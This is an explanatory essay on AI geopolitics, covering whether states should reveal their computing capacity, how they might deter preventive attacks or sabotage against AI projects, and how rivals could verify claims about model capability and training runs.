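A large computing cluster is difficult to hide from satellites, and a rival would need chips, electricity and perhaps two years to build its own. A state with ten similar clusters can move much of the work of any one to the others. Green and Long's reasoning therefore supports disclosing how much computing power the country has.

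A rival can also respond to a cluster by attacking it, which takes much less time than building its own. A state with only one large cluster should be more careful about what it reveals, especially details such as which substation supplies the cluster or how long its cooling would last in a power cut. The state could let a rival verify its total computing power while keeping those details private.

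A state that followed this advice would show its hardware and hide its best methods, so rivals would probably underestimate its AI. They might be calmer for a while, then be shocked when the state released a model.

### Protecting a project without alarming rivals

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the work by Kreps and colleagues, describes three strategies that a state could use, alone or together, to avert a preventive attack on its AI development. The attacker might use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins, and might target chip factories, power stations or researchers as well as data centres.

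| Strategy | What it could involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Air defences, concealment, spare capacity, or striking the rival's means of attack first | The state pays most of the cost in advance, and the attacker can choose whatever is still exposed |
| Threaten and respond | Promising to retaliate | The rival may doubt that a small attack would bring a serious response, or expect nobody to identify it |
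| Reassure and reward | Openness, shared technology, or leaving data centres vulnerable on purpose | Rivals tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions |

A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a follower, which might gladly lose a weak AI industry if it could destroy the leader's much stronger one. The leader may therefore have to threaten something else that the follower values.

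These strategies can undermine one another. Mueller writes that a state can't maximise "both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Burying a data centre makes an attack less likely to succeed, but a rival may conclude that the owner wants to build something nobody can stop. Hendrycks and colleagues discourage fortification in their plan for mutual sabotage for this reason. Openness may reduce a rival's hostility but also show it where to strike. Attacking the rival's weapons first protects the project but also confirms the rival's worst fears.

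Mueller thinks some measures mostly avoid this conflict. Getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who doesn't attack. He also favours spare capacity, such as backup data centres, because it can't be used to invade a neighbour. That argument is less convincing for AI, because a rival that relies on being able to stop a dangerous project will worry about a backup that keeps the project running.

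He also advises the leader not to exaggerate the military power that advanced AI will bring. The American government has limited control over such claims, because companies attract investment by promising enormous breakthroughs. Verification could help the leader by showing that its systems are less powerful than its companies' advertising suggests.

Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s. If it comes sooner, states will have less time to build spare data centres or reassure rivals.

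### Whether proof of a lead invites attack

Suppose a follower thinks the leader is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 24 months ahead, and that any lead over 12 months would be decisive. Without verification, it sees a 50 per cent chance that the lead is decisive. Whether it attacks depends on how sure of that it has to be.

| Certainty the follower needs | If the lead is only suspected | If the leader proves its exact lead |
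|---|---|---|
| 40% | Attacks every leader | Attacks only leaders more than 12 months ahead |
| 60% | Attacks no one | Attacks only leaders more than 12 months ahead |

Proof of a decisive lead is therefore more dangerous than suspicion only if the follower would hold back while in doubt. China and the United States would probably hold back from an open military attack on each other, since either could answer with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is much less risky and the attacker may escape blame, so a state might try it on suspicion alone. Proving that a lead is modest could then prevent some sabotage, while proving that it is very large could make open attack more likely.

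The follower may also have better options. Mueller points out that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and put it to better use. It would then want American data centres to keep running, and proof that the American companies were ahead would make them more attractive to spies.

It is also uncertain how decisive a lead could be. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI would let one country safely disarm another that had well-protected nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every missile, bomber and submarine at the first attempt, using a plan it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys and move its launchers at random. If Fearon is right, a follower with nuclear weapons has much less reason to panic about falling behind. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, and a government that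 expected to lose its deterrent might attack even if it was wrong.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the closest historical example, and it is discouraging. It gave IAEA inspectors extensive access to Iran's civilian nuclear plants but much less to its military bases, partly, according to Coe and Vaynman, because visits to the bases could have given the United States targeting information. In May 2025, years after the United States had left the agreement, the inspectors reported that Iran had just over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Israel attacked two weeks later, and the United States joined in.

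Nobody outside the governments involved knows how much the inspectors' reports influenced the decision to attack Iran. Israel had its own intelligence and had considered an attack for years. Unlike China or the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Still, verified evidence of a growing capability did not reassure Iran's enemies.

### What privacy-preserving proofs can protect

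Verification that reveals only whether a state has kept to a limit would ease the transparency–security trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it would make cheating easier to detect without giving the monitoring state an advantage in a conflict. In Vaynman and Volpe's table, it could move AI out of the "dead zone" and closer to nuclear technology. Outsiders would still struggle to tell military from civilian uses, but a state could accept close monitoring because the monitoring would reveal little beyond its compliance.

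States have tried to get a similar result with a neutral monitor that reports only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that the monitor may be biased or that spies may infiltrate its team, as American spies reportedly did with the weapons inspectors in Iraq. A sealed device can't be bribed, but both sides have to trust whoever made it.

How much such methods can protect depends on the secret:

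- Model weights and training methods are the easiest to protect, because a well-designed proof keeps them hidden.
- Locations are harder. A chip could report on its work without giving its address, but a rival looking for undeclared data centres will want a complete list of the declared ones.
- The leader's position can't stay secret if it is the claim being proved.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state monitors another in the hope of learning that it has not armed, and that fact does not harm the monitored state. But if a government proves that its AI is the best in the world, that fact may itself provoke an attack. Privacy-preserving methods are therefore better suited to showing that both sides have kept to an agreed limit than to showing which is ahead.

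### What a rival can check today

Even the safer claims are hard to check at present. As of late 2026, the main possibilities are roughly these:

| Claim | Can a rival check it now? | What the check may expose |
|---|---|---|
| A published model can do a certain task | Yes, by downloading it or buying access | Almost nothing new |
| A known data centre is about a certain size | Yes, with satellites and a visit | Layout, power supply and security |
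| An unreleased model reaches a certain score | Partly. Foreign experts could test it under supervision, while cryptographic proofs are still slow for large models | The score, and sometimes the model's design |
| A training run stayed below a limit | Not reliably against a determined cheat | An upper limit on the run, and perhaps details of the work |
| No better model or larger run exists anywhere | No | Potentially every major site and many of the staff |

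A supervised test needs no new technology. The owner could keep the model on its own computers and let foreign experts question it. The experts would learn what that model could do, but they would have to take the owner's word that it was the owner's best model. They would also reveal something about their own government's worries through the questions they chose.

The claims in the last two rows would do the most to rule out a rival's worst fears. To check them, Baker and colleagues' 2025 study of AI verification proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Three layers are technical and still need research, and the other three rely on people. The study covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

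The verification layers that rely on people could start sooner, because governments already know how to interview engineers and protect whistleblowers. They also pose some of the greatest security risks. An engineer who honestly answers an inspector's questions about the size of a training run may accidentally reveal how the laboratory did it. A foreign intelligence service will also know whom to approach.
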